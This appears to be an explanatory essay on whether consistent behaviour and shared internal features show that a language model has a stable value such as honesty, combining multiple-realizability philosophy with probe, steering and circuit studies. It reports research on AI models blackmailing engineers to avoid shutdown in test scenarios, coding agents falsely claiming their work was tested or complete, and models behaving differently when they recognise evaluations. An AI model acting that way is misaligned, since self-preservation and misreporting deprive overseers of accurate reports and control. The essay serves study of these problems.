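# Multiple realizability and shared internal features as evidence for stable AI values

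## What does it mean to say that a model has a stable value?

Developers train the leading language models, which are neural networks that produce text, to act on values such as honesty. People then use these models in far more situations than anyone could test beforehand. A *stable value* is a disposition to act on a standard even in situations unlike those in the model's training and testing. To argue that a model's honesty is stable, developers can show that it behaves honestly across many different situations, or they can look inside the network and show that the same component is at work in all of them. Both arguments have a known weakness, and neither includes direct evidence from untested situations.

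### How values get into a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue a sermon or a scam letter equally well. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start this stage from a written description of the behavior they want. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The AI company Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values intended for its Claude models. Developers then train the model to imitate good example answers, to favor the better of two answers, or to earn a high score on practice tasks (reinforcement learning). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior aligns with the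 constitution's values.

Developers try to make a model honest by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs look right. Many different adjustments can produce the same outputs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small model on different background documents, which attributed certain cheese preferences either to a liking for affordable things or to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the "affordable" copy preferred cheaper items when asked about art, transportation and fashion, while the "American" copy endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese chats alone did not determine which value a model learned.

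Developers also cannot train a model on every situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and traces a failure in Claude 4 models to a gap in training coverage. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown when working as agents (using tools on their own, rather than answering questions in a chat). The great majority of the relevant safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting.

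Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the evaluation it had failed cut its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, but training on lookalike scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. A much smaller set of chats, in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, brought the rate close to zero and also improved results on a broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call this surprising because the chats involved no tools. Good conduct therefore carries over from advising to acting only in some cases, and the researchers could not reliably predict which.

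Testing has the same limit. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how well models describe their own behavior, notes that long tasks involving tools or several parties take a lot of resources to construct and are hard to measure faithfully. Asking the model what it would do doesn't solve this, because the study found that models' self-descriptions reflected a general theory of how AI systems behave and contained little specific to the model giving them.

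Another problem is that models may recognize a test. Under the constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it suspects it is being tested. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's report that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

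### A model that will not misreport test results

Suppose a model will not misreport the results of software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. People use this model in two *contexts*, or types of situation. In the chat context, a developer pastes in a log that shows 37 of 40 tests passing and asks how to word an update for a client who expects them all to pass. The honest model advises naming the three failures. In the coding context, the model edits the code itself, runs the 40 tests, finds that three fail, and again names the failures in its report, which the developer will read instead of the log.

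Real coding agents fall well short of this. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, overstated success was by far the most common kind. Anthropic's system card lists, among the model's shortcomings, a case that could serve as the running example, in which Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not.

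A false report isn't necessarily dishonest. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent said its fix ensured that certain database tables would exist, but the code discarded every instruction for creating them. This seems to have been a mistake rather than a lie, since the agent discovered the problem only when the user came back with the same errors.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoid having to judge intent by comparing an agent's final report with the log of its own actions, which the agent can see. They asked twelve models to review collections of files small enough to read in full. In 67.9% of runs the agent left at least one file unopened, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In roughly half of the incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything,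 and in about another quarter it didn't mention the gap. The instructions did not encourage deception. Neither study measured how the same models behave when a person asks them for advice about reporting, so the figures don't show whether these agents lack the value altogether or have it only in some contexts.

### What researchers can see inside

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word, and updates the list at each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that researchers often study, the list has 3,584 entries.

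A *feature* is a pattern in the activations that represents something. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives examples ranging from an ear detector in an image model to the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often model a feature as a direction, so activations that lie further in that direction indicate more of what the feature represents.

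Suppose a network has only three activations, which average (5, 2, 4) over the model's honest answers in the chat and (3, 1, 2) over its dishonest answers. Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one gives (2, 1, 2), the honesty direction for the chat. For the coding agent's reports, the activations average (4, 3, 5) over honest reports and (3, 1, 3) over misreports, so the honesty direction there is (1, 2, 2).

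*Cosine similarity* measures how nearly two directions agree. Multiply the entries pairwise, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

(2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89

A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. If the agent's direction had been (2, −2, −1), the numerator would have been 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and the two contexts would have shared no honesty direction.

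A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off the activations. A crude probe based on the chat direction multiplies each activation by the matching number in (2, 1, 2) and adds the results. The honest average scores 20 and the dishonest average 11, so a cutoff of 15.5 separates them. A new answer with activations (4, 2, 4) scores 18, so the probe classifies it as honest.

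*Steering* means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model is running, to see how its behavior changes. Adding (2, 1, 2) to the dishonest average, (3, 1, 2), gives the honest average, (5, 2, 4). If the model then starts naming the failed tests, the direction has some causal effect on its behavior. A probe cannot show this, because it may be detecting something that merely accompanies honest answers, such as a cautious tone.

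A *circuit* is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out a given task, such as checking a draft report against the test log. The later parts of the network that take in a feature and use it to produce output are *downstream* of that feature.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to ten human values from psychology, including benevolence and security. It computed two directions for each value by subtracting averages, as above. The first came from answers the model gave without any instruction about values, and the second from answers it gave after a prompt told it to hold the value. Both directions worked for steering. On an English questionnaire with a six-point scale, the uninstructed direction raised the Qwen model's score for the target value by 1.86 points on average, and the instructed direction raised it by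 2.44.

The two directions for a given value also pointed partly the same way. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part that lay along the other and steered again with the remainder. The uninstructed remainder now added only 0.23 points, but the instructed one still added 1.31. So the two ways of producing the same value share some internal mechanisms, and prompting also involves something of its own. Two contexts will often share a feature only partly, as they do here.

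### Stable values, consistent behavior and unified internals

To say that a model has a stable value is to make a claim about what it would do, including in situations it hasn't faced, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) adopts the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action. Rokeach added that values show most clearly when something challenges them. A model that reports failed tests when nobody minds hearing about them therefore gives little evidence that it has a stable value of honesty. Pressure can also affect how honest a model is. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models, because it more often went along with system prompts (the standing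 instructions that a business gives the model) that asked it to assert things it knew to be false.

*Behavioral consistency* means that the model acts in line with the value in every context tested. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), a measured profile describes a model only to the extent that it stays the same across questions, framings and tasks. Many measured traits don't meet this standard. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares nine models on eleven traits in five deployment contexts, and no single ranking of the models fits all five. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.66 and fell as low as 0.36 for fear. Fear is very different from honesty, but the result is a reason to distrust any score that comes from only one context.

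*Internal unity* means that the same internal feature or mechanism produces the value-relevant behavior in different contexts. A feature that is active in both the chat and the coding agent but does not affect what the model writes would not qualify. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), a study of personality traits in language models, similarly requires that expressions of a trait activate its internal representation, and that intervening on the representation shift the model's responses toward the trait while leaving them coherent.

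Consistency and unity can come apart. For the model with three failed tests to report, that gives four possibilities:

| | Behavior consistent | Behavior inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Internals shared | The model names the failures in both contexts. One honesty feature drives both, and steering against it produces misreports in both. | The same honesty feature is active in both contexts. It leads to honest advice in the chat, but in the coding agent a strong push toward finishing the task outweighs it, and the report says that all tests passed. |
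| Internals separate | The model names the failures in both contexts. In the chat this comes from patterns it learned from ethical advice, in the coding agent from a habit of copying the test program's summary line. Steering against one leaves the other intact. | The advice patterns keep the model honest in the chat. Nothing comparable is at work in the coding agent, which reports success. |

The model's outputs distinguish only the columns, while its active features distinguish only the rows.

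The difference between the rows matters when conditions change. Suppose the test program crashes halfway and prints no summary line. The agent that reported honestly by copying that line now has nothing to copy, and its perfect record didn't reveal this weakness. An agent with a general honesty feature might still report honestly, but the feature doesn't guarantee it, since the model in the upper right cell has one and misreports anyway. The two inconsistent models look the same from outside but need different repairs, because one has an honesty feature that something else overrides, while the other has nothing in its coding behavior to strengthen.

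Both kinds of evidence are therefore open to objection. Consistent behavior can come from several different mechanisms, which philosophers call multiple realizability. In an example from He and colleagues, a cash register is adding whether it works in decimal or binary, and whether it is made of mechanical parts or silicon. A shared feature can also contribute to several behaviors, depending on what the downstream parts of the network do with it.

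Both objections make it hard to say how much each kind of evidence should count in a *safety argument*, though neither shows that the evidence is worthless. A safety argument is a structured case, based on stated evidence, that a model is safe enough for a given use. Suppose a company is about to let the model approve software releases overnight, with no person reading the logs. The company has a record of honest reports from forty contexts, none of which involve approving releases, and a finding that one feature underlies the honesty in two of them. It is unclear whether the record or the finding better predicts what the model will do when it approves releases.

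## Does it matter for a value what mechanism produces the behavior?

A company might trust its model to approve releases because the model reported honestly in forty other contexts. Whether this generalization is reasonable depends on what the cases have in common. If they share only the outcome, an honest report, they may be weak evidence that the model will be honest when approving releases. Philosophers of mind have argued about this kind of generalization since the 1960s, mostly using pain as their example.

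### One state, many mechanisms

In 1967, Hilary Putnam attacked a popular theory that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, so that pain, for instance, is a certain kind of neural activity. In the central passage, which Kim (1992) quotes in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, Putnam argues that anyone who holds the theory has to find one physical and chemical state that humans, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The anatomy of these brains differs so much that Putnam thought the theory almost certainly false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that the theory was also meant to cover every mental state, so one mental state with different physical bases in two species would refute it.

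The mechanism that produces a state or behavior in a given case is its *realizer*. Putnam claims that pain has many realizers. In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor noted that this is ordinary for things people define by what they do. A mousetrap, for example, can be a spring and a bar or a sheet of glue. They argued that a theory of mind should likewise define mental states by their causes and effects, a position known as functionalism. On this view, pain is whatever internal state is caused by tissue damage and causes crying out and a wish for relief. A functionalist could similarly define honesty as whatever internal state leads from knowledge of an unwelcome fact to a true report of it.

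*Special Sciences* (Fodor, 1974) then extended the idea from minds to the sciences in general. Its example is Gresham's law, the economic generalization that people hoard money of high intrinsic value and spend the rest. Some payments involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some a signed check. No category of physics covers all of these and nothing else. Yet the law, if true, supports predictions about payments nobody has observed, including payments in materials nobody has yet used as money. On this view, a category can be good for prediction even when its members have nothing interesting in common physically.

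Fodor also explained why such laws have exceptions. Suppose there is a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂. Each S₁ situation consists of one of the physical states P₁, P₂, … Pₙ, and by the laws of physics nearly all of these lead to some state that counts as S₂. If one of them, P′, doesn't, then every S₁ situation that consists of P′ is an exception to the higher-level law, even though no physical law has been broken.

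This fits the coding agent from the running example well. Let S₁ be the agent finishing a job with failed tests, and S₂ a report that names them. One realizer is checking the draft report against the test log, which leads to S₂. Another is the habit of copying the summary line, which a crash of the test program turns into P′. Someone who knows only the generalization "this agent reports its failures" can say that it usually holds, but they need to know about the copying to say when it won't hold.

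For language models, the important case is a single system that realizes the same state in different ways at different times. Fodor allowed for this too, writing that different neural structures could serve the same psychological function "across times or across organisms". In 1993, the philosopher Terence Horgan went further and suggested that one person's brain might have several ways of realizing the same mental state, even given its structure at a single moment.

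Brains provide some evidence for this. After an injury, other tissue can take over a lost ability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the recovered ability is typically worse than the original. Brain scans also sometimes show activity in different areas when the same person repeats the same task. The scans are the closer parallel to a language model, because its weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it. The same network advises a developer in a chat and edits the code, but different parts of it could produce the two behaviors. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

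### What jade says about tests

Kim accepted that mental states have many realizers but argued that Fodor had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. His example is the statement "jade is green". Jade is two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. The statement therefore amounts to two claims, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green.

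Suppose someone checks the records and finds that all the millions of green samples were jadeite. Every sample still fits the statement "jade is green", but none was nephrite. The claim that nephrite is green therefore has no support, and we should no longer consider the statement about jade well confirmed.

Kim describes the failure in terms of projectibility. A category is *projectible* if its observed members are good evidence about its unobserved members. "Coins in my pocket" is not projectible. A person can establish that the coins are all copper by checking every one, but the coins already checked are weak evidence about the rest. No developer can test a model in every context it will encounter, so an argument from tests needs a projectible category.

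It may seem that a category with two sorts of members should still get some credit from tests of one sort. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, restates Kim's general reason for denying this with a medical example:

1. Doctors have 50,000 records of people with arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and no contrary cases.
2. Everyone in those records belongs to the category "people who have arthritis or lupus".
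3. If that category were projectible, the records would strongly confirm that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus.
4. That claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus.
5. So the records would support a claim about lupus, although they contain no information about lupus at all.

Anyone could use the same trick to confirm almost anything by adding an "or". Kim considers the objection that emeralds are also a mixed category, since every emerald is either African or non-African. He answers that this "or" is harmless because African and non-African emeralds are the same kind of stone. An "or" is a problem when the two groups lack the similarity needed to draw conclusions about one from observations of the other.

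Kim then returns to pain, supposing that its only possible realizers are one neural state in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If pain is the property of being in some state that plays the pain role, then it is the property of being in one of these three states, and calling all three "pain" doesn't make them more alike. Say psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. This is true because of how human brains are wired, and Martian brains are wired differently, so the human data give no reason to expect that such pains make Martians anxious. Kim concludes that there can be sciences of human pain and of reptile pain, each with its own sound generalizations, but no science of pain as such. Colin Klein later found the same pattern in materials science, where few discoveries about brittle steel also apply to brittle glass.

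The same argument applies to the model. Suppose it produced honest reports in all forty tested contexts by checking each report against the log, but will produce the reports on overnight releases by copying the summary line. The forty tests then give the company little evidence about whether the overnight reports will be honest, just as examining jadeite gives a buyer little evidence about nephrite.

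A rough calculation shows how much the mechanism can affect a prediction of honesty. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after n successes in n trials as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If one mechanism produces the behavior in every context, honesty in all forty tested contexts gives 41/42, or about 98%. But if mechanism A handled all forty, there may be a different mechanism, B, with a 30% chance of handling the releases. B has no trials, so the rule gives it 1/2, and the overall estimate falls to 0.7 × 0.976 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 83%. If A and B had each handled twenty of the tested contexts, the rule would give 21/22 for each, or about 95% whichever one handles the releases.

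The figures of 1/2 for an untested mechanism and 30% are arbitrary, but the comparison between the three cases doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. The company loses a few points because the model has two mechanisms, and far more if it has tested only one of them. Kim's argument therefore applies when some mechanism has gone untested, not to behavioral testing in general. But the company can't tell from forty honest reports whether that has happened, because they look the same either way.

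### Why different mechanisms might still agree

Fodor replied to Kim in a 1997 sequel, also titled *Special Sciences*. According to Loewer (2009), in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*, Kim assumes that if two descriptions apply to exactly the same things, either both are projectible or neither is. Part of Fodor's reply was to deny this, on the ground that evidence supports a claim only under a particular description. On this view, "pain" is a term in a science with its own laws, but the long list of neural states that realize pain is not, so psychologists can generalize from observed cases to new ones using "pain" but not using the list.

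Kim had already answered a version of this in 1992, writing that it merely locates a problem and doesn't solve it. He seems to be right, at least about predicting a model. Filing the company's forty reports under "honest" instead of "produced by A or B" doesn't make the model easier to predict.

Fodor also objected that only jadeite and nephrite could be jade, whereas the list of things that could realize pain is open, since even a silicon creature might feel it. Block thinks this helps Kim, because it is harder to generalize over a list that nobody can complete. The list of mechanisms that could produce honest behavior in language models is surely open too, since further training, or just a new tool, could bring in one that no test has covered.

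Fodor's best point is simply that reliable regularities do hold across very different materials, with many examples in economics and biology. He admitted that he had no idea why. Loewer quotes him marveling that the motions of particles "manage somehow to converge on stable macro-level properties". Loewer finds Fodor's picture immensely implausible because it treats the laws of economics or psychology as basic facts in addition to the laws of physics.

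Loewer takes an example from Philip Kitcher that suggests a less mysterious answer. In the early eighteenth century, John Arbuthnot went through 82 years of London birth records and found more boys than girls in every year. In principle, someone could explain this completely by tracing the physical history of each birth and adding up the results, but that would make the pattern look like a gigantic coincidence. R. A. Fisher explained it much better by showing how natural selection can favor an unequal ratio of births. The pregnancies don't all share a single mechanism, but selection explains why boys outnumber girls each year, which gives us a reason to expect the same next year.

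Block uses this kind of reason to build a general reply to Kim. The laws of nature limit the ways to build something that does a complicated job, and the more complicated the job, the fewer the ways. A real teacup couldn't talk as teacups do in Walt Disney's films, because anything that talks needs far more structure than a teacup has. Within those limits, evolution, learning and deliberate design push different systems toward similar results. For example, children who learn fractions from different teachers by different methods end up with much the same understanding.

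Only some properties will therefore carry over between realizers. Block takes an example of one that does from the psychologist Roger Shepard. If an animal has learned to respond to one thing, its tendency to respond to another falls off exponentially as the two become less alike. Shepard found this curve in pigeons' perception of color and people's perception of Morse code, and showed that a good engineer would build it into any creature with certain simple needs. Block would expect to find it in other evolved creatures too.

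Block's example of a property that doesn't carry over comes from the Second World War, when pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain from old dental work done without a local anesthetic. Evolution is very unlikely to have selected for this. It is a quirk of how human bodies realize pain, so there is little reason to expect it in a Martian. Block concludes that whether a category is projectible depends on the property being projected, and that projectibility comes in degrees. Even the greenness of jadeite is slight evidence that nephrite is green, since people classed both as jade partly for their looks.

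In a language model, training plays the part of evolution and design. Developers adjust the whole network toward outputs that score well, so if the scoring favors accurate reports in both chats and coding tasks, mechanisms A and B should both produce accurate reports in similar situations. That is a reason to trust the results from the forty contexts even if nobody knows how many mechanisms produced them. B's behavior when the test program crashes is more like the pilots' toothache, because if no training task included a crash, training never pushed B toward the right answer there.

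This limits how much reassurance the company can take from Block. The pressure that makes different mechanisms agree is weakest in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones a stable value has to cover. It also matters what behavior the pressure selected for. Block remarks that natural selection favors whatever works, regardless of its internal mechanism. If graders can't check reports and reward the ones that sound thorough, every mechanism in the network may converge on sounding thorough. The network would then behave consistently across contexts, but this consistency would have little to do with honesty.

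Still, perhaps few compact networks can report accurately on hundreds of different tasks without some general way of comparing a claim with the facts. If so, a long and varied record of accurate reports would be evidence of a general mechanism, and the company would have more reason to expect an accurate report when the test program crashes. But Block says nobody knows how strongly such constraints limit the ways a mind can be built.

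### Which differences between mechanisms count

Any two mechanisms differ in some respect, so Kim's argument needs a way to set aside differences that don't matter. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro proposed one in 2000, using corkscrews. A red corkscrew and a blue one remove corks in the same way. Shapiro argued that a steel one and an aluminum one do too, because the two metals are equally suited to the job. A better example of two different ways would be a waiter's corkscrew, which levers the cork out, and a device that pushes air through the cork with a needle.

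Shapiro then poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks a state has several realizers. If the supposed realizers share most of the properties that matter for the job, they are one realizer. If they share few, little will be true of both, and the generalizations that cover both will be "numbingly dull", such as the statement that all mousetraps can catch mice.

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned the test into a set of conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from a 2012 paper and *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). Two systems realize the same state in different ways only if they perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences help explain how each system performs it. The differences must also go beyond ordinary variation between individuals.

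Polger and Shapiro apply this test to an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but noticeably worse than normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro argue that the unusual wiring explains this difference, not what the two groups' vision has in common. They therefore don't count the rewired brain as a second realizer of vision, though it looks like one. In their 2016 book, they do count camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects as different realizers of vision.

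By this standard, checking the log and copying the summary line are two realizers of honest reporting, because they produce a true report in different ways. Two honesty features might point in slightly different directions in activation space but feed into the same later processing and lead to the same reports. Such features are more like steel and aluminum, and would not count as different realizers. A difference that affects only the wording, such as the model being blunt in one context and tactful in another, would not count either.

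Shapiro's dilemma raises much the same problem for the company as Kim's jade. Because A and B work so differently, few things are true of both. Both name the failures when the test program has run to the end and printed a correct summary, but that is close to a description of the tests the company has already run.

For predicting behavior, though, Polger and Shapiro's conditions need an addition. They wanted to settle whether mental states are brain states, and for that it is enough to compare how two systems do a job they both do now. The company also has to think about conditions that haven't arisen yet. Aluminum bends more easily than steel, so a stubborn enough cork would separate the two corkscrews. A difference between mechanisms matters to the company if it would change the report in some situation the model might meet, even if it has made no difference in any situation so far. (It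 also matters how finely one describes the mechanisms, since almost any two will look alike from far enough away.)

Having several mechanisms is not always bad, either. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in her review of the 2016 book that its conditions would exclude many cases of biological robustness, in which an organism keeps performing a function after its underlying parts change. A coding agent that both checked the log and copied the summary line, and flagged any mismatch, would be safer than one that did only one of these. Kim's worry is about a model that relies on A in some contexts and B in others, with no backup in either.

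### If behaving honestly is all there is to honesty

Someone might object that the company is asking the wrong question. If the model reports honestly in every setting, then it values honesty, and the mechanism behind its honesty matters only to engineers. Whether this is right depends on what a value is. Philosophers have mostly discussed the question for belief and desire, but their answers extend fairly easily to values.

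In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that to believe something is to match closely enough a stereotype made up of dispositions to act, feel and think in certain ways. For example, a person who believes that a shop closes on Sundays will go on Saturday, and will be surprised if its lights are on the next day. When someone matches the stereotype only partly, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether they have the belief. Someone who takes this view of values can say that a model that gives honest advice in the chat but misreports its own test results has part of the profile of an honest agent, and that there is no further fact about whether it is "really" honest.

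Interpretationists hold that a creature has whatever beliefs and desires figure in the best overall interpretation of its behavior. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this theory to a chatbot in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* An interpreter has to make sense of the whole pattern of behavior and may attribute a different value from the one the developers intended. For the half-honest model, an interpreter could attribute a desire to please whoever is reading instead of honesty. That desire could explain both behaviors, because a developer who asks for advice is pleased to get sound advice and one who is waiting for finished code is pleased to hear that all the tests passed.

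The remaining answer is that values are inside the system. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers sets researchers the goal of working out from a model's internals what it believes, what it wants and how likely it takes various things to be, ideally as a running log. This project fits naturally with the view that having a value means having an internal representation that plays a certain role. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) say that such a representation would have to be a component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so to drive appropriate behavior.

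They also distinguish two things that researchers often conflate under the word "feature": the vehicle, which is the pattern in the activations, and the content, which is what that pattern represents. Two different vehicles could have the same content. For example, a model might represent "this report would mislead the reader" with one pattern in the chat and a very different one in the coding agent. Someone who thinks values are representations could then say that the model has the same value in both places. So even an account based on the model's internals doesn't remove Kim's problem, because steering experiments on one vehicle might reveal nothing about the other.

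### The machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that poses a problem for accounts that rely on behavior alone. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. Its replies can be as witty as its programmers' own. But the machine only searches a list, and Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own.

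In an honest version, the programmers keep only conversations in which the machine's replies are honest, so a developer who asks how to word the client update gets the same advice the honest model would give.

If values are just dispositions to produce certain outputs, this machine values honesty until its list runs out. An interpretationist who looks only at outputs has to agree. Most people find this hard to accept, because the machine doesn't understand what a test is. Schwitzgebel's account may be able to avoid this conclusion, because his stereotypes include dispositions to feel and to think, which the machine lacks. Interpretationists can require that a good interpretation also fit what goes on inside, but then whether something is a value depends partly on mechanism.

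Another response is that no such machine could exist. If a person has just 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, thirty turns require 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, stored conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* goes further and argues that the machine doesn't have a mind, because the functions of a mind limit what can carry them out, and a lookup table can't.

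That is a fair point about real systems, but it doesn't help a definition of value that would count the machine as honest if it did exist. The point also applies to language models. A network with billions of parameters can't store 10⁹⁰ conversations, so it isn't a lookup table and has to reuse its parts from one conversation to another. We can't infer from the network's size how far this reuse extends, or whether the same parts keep reports honest in both the chat and the coding agent.

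Suppose someone accepts the strange conclusion and calls the machine honest. They still can't tell from its thirty perfect turns what it will print on the thirty-first, but they could see from the list that the stored conversations end at turn thirty. So even if honesty consists of behavior, as they believe, the best evidence about what the machine will do next is inside it.

Knowing where the machine's answers came from could also help them. Every stored conversation is a separate entry, so in a sense the machine has a different realizer for each one. By Kim's reasoning, a thousand honest entries should be no evidence about the rest. But if an observer knows that the same programmers wrote the whole list and meant every entry to be honest, a sample of a thousand is good evidence about the others. As in Fisher's point about births, a shared origin can justify a generalization without a shared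 mechanism, as long as the unobserved cases come from the same origin. The programmers never wrote a thirty-first turn, so the generalization doesn't extend to it.

What a value is and how to find out about it are separate questions, as they are for ordinary dispositions such as fragility. People can understand the word "fragile" without a theory of molecules. But to find out whether a particular unbroken pane of glass is fragile, an inspector may do better to look for tiny cracks than to count the years it has survived. Someone who thinks a value consists entirely of behavior can want to look inside the model for the same reason.

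Someone who thinks values are representations also needs evidence about behavior, because a model may represent that a report is misleading and send it anyway. On a purely representational account, that model would have the value, but the value wouldn't be stable, because a stable value has to show in what the model does.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, argue that multiple realizability doesn't entitle students of the mind to ignore mechanisms, though Fodor's followers sometimes concluded that it does. They use chess as an example. People can play it with carved pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But suppose an observer has to work out the rules by watching a game. The pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which is a strong clue that they all move in the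 same way. That clue is useful on an ordinary board even though it might be missing with coconuts. Developers who want to know what a model will do are in the observer's position, because training doesn't give them a list of the rules the model has learned.

Behavioral and mechanistic evidence are also less separate than the philosophical debate can make them seem. Williams and colleagues recommend behavioral studies that go beyond counting successes and look for the patterns of failure that a particular algorithm would produce. One such study would delete the summary line from the test program's output. This would distinguish an agent that copies the line from one that reads the log, without requiring access to the model's activations. But a tester would be unlikely to try it without already suspecting that the agent might be copying.

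## Does the same behavior come from different mechanisms in language models?

Deleting the summary line would show whether one agent copies it. Interpretability researchers ask more generally whether a model that does the same thing in two settings uses the same mechanism in both. They have mostly studied small open models, often on tasks with a single right answer because such tasks are easy to score and vary.

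### Many versions of one task

Rai, Geva and Yao used four tasks of this kind in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). In one, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In another, called entity binding, it reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to name the object in a given box. The other two are addition and continuing a repeated sequence. They tested GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and two models with seven to eight billion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

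To find a circuit, the researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the model's components, including attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Its edges are the connections through which one component affects a later one. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, for example one in which a random name replaces the second "John".
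2. Estimate how much the model's answer depends on each edge, by working out what would happen if that edge carried its activations from the corrupted prompt instead.
3. Average these estimates over 600 prompts and keep the top 5% of edges.

The edges that remain are the circuit. The next question is whether it does the job without the rest of the network. The researchers replace everything outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt and measure the margin m, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. *Faithfulness* compares this margin with the full model's:

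faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Suppose the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 when corrupted activations replace every edge, and 4.2 when only the circuit is intact. Faithfulness is then (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.8. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than corrupting every edge. Scores can go above 1 or below 0.

Rai and colleagues then wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. They added a third person to the sentence about the store, changed the order of the names, or asked about a different position in the list of boxes. They found a circuit for each variant separately and tried it on the others. They counted a circuit as transferring if it did about as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

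They made 136 such comparisons across the three models. In 43 pairs, both circuits worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in the remaining 7, neither did.

The seven failures are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms, and they make up only about 5% of the pairs. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. One variant may need everything the other needs and something more. In Llama, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also covered sums of two, but a circuit for adding two did not cover sums of three. A one-way result could also come from two distinct mechanisms that partly overlap.

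Some of the differences are large. When Qwen had to name the first of eight objects, the circuit for that position had a faithfulness of 0.93. The same circuit scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. This difference isn't visible in the model's accuracy, which was 96.2% for the first object and 99.2% for the seventh. Kim's worry about jade therefore applies to real networks, because a study of how Qwen finds the first object would be a poor guide to how it finds the eighth. But Block's reply also holds up. Accuracy stayed high even though the mechanism changed, presumably because training favored right answers at every position.

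Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from entity binding, a task that models may solve with unusually varied mechanisms, so 43 out of 136 is not a general rate for language models. All nine pairs from the sequence task transferred both ways.

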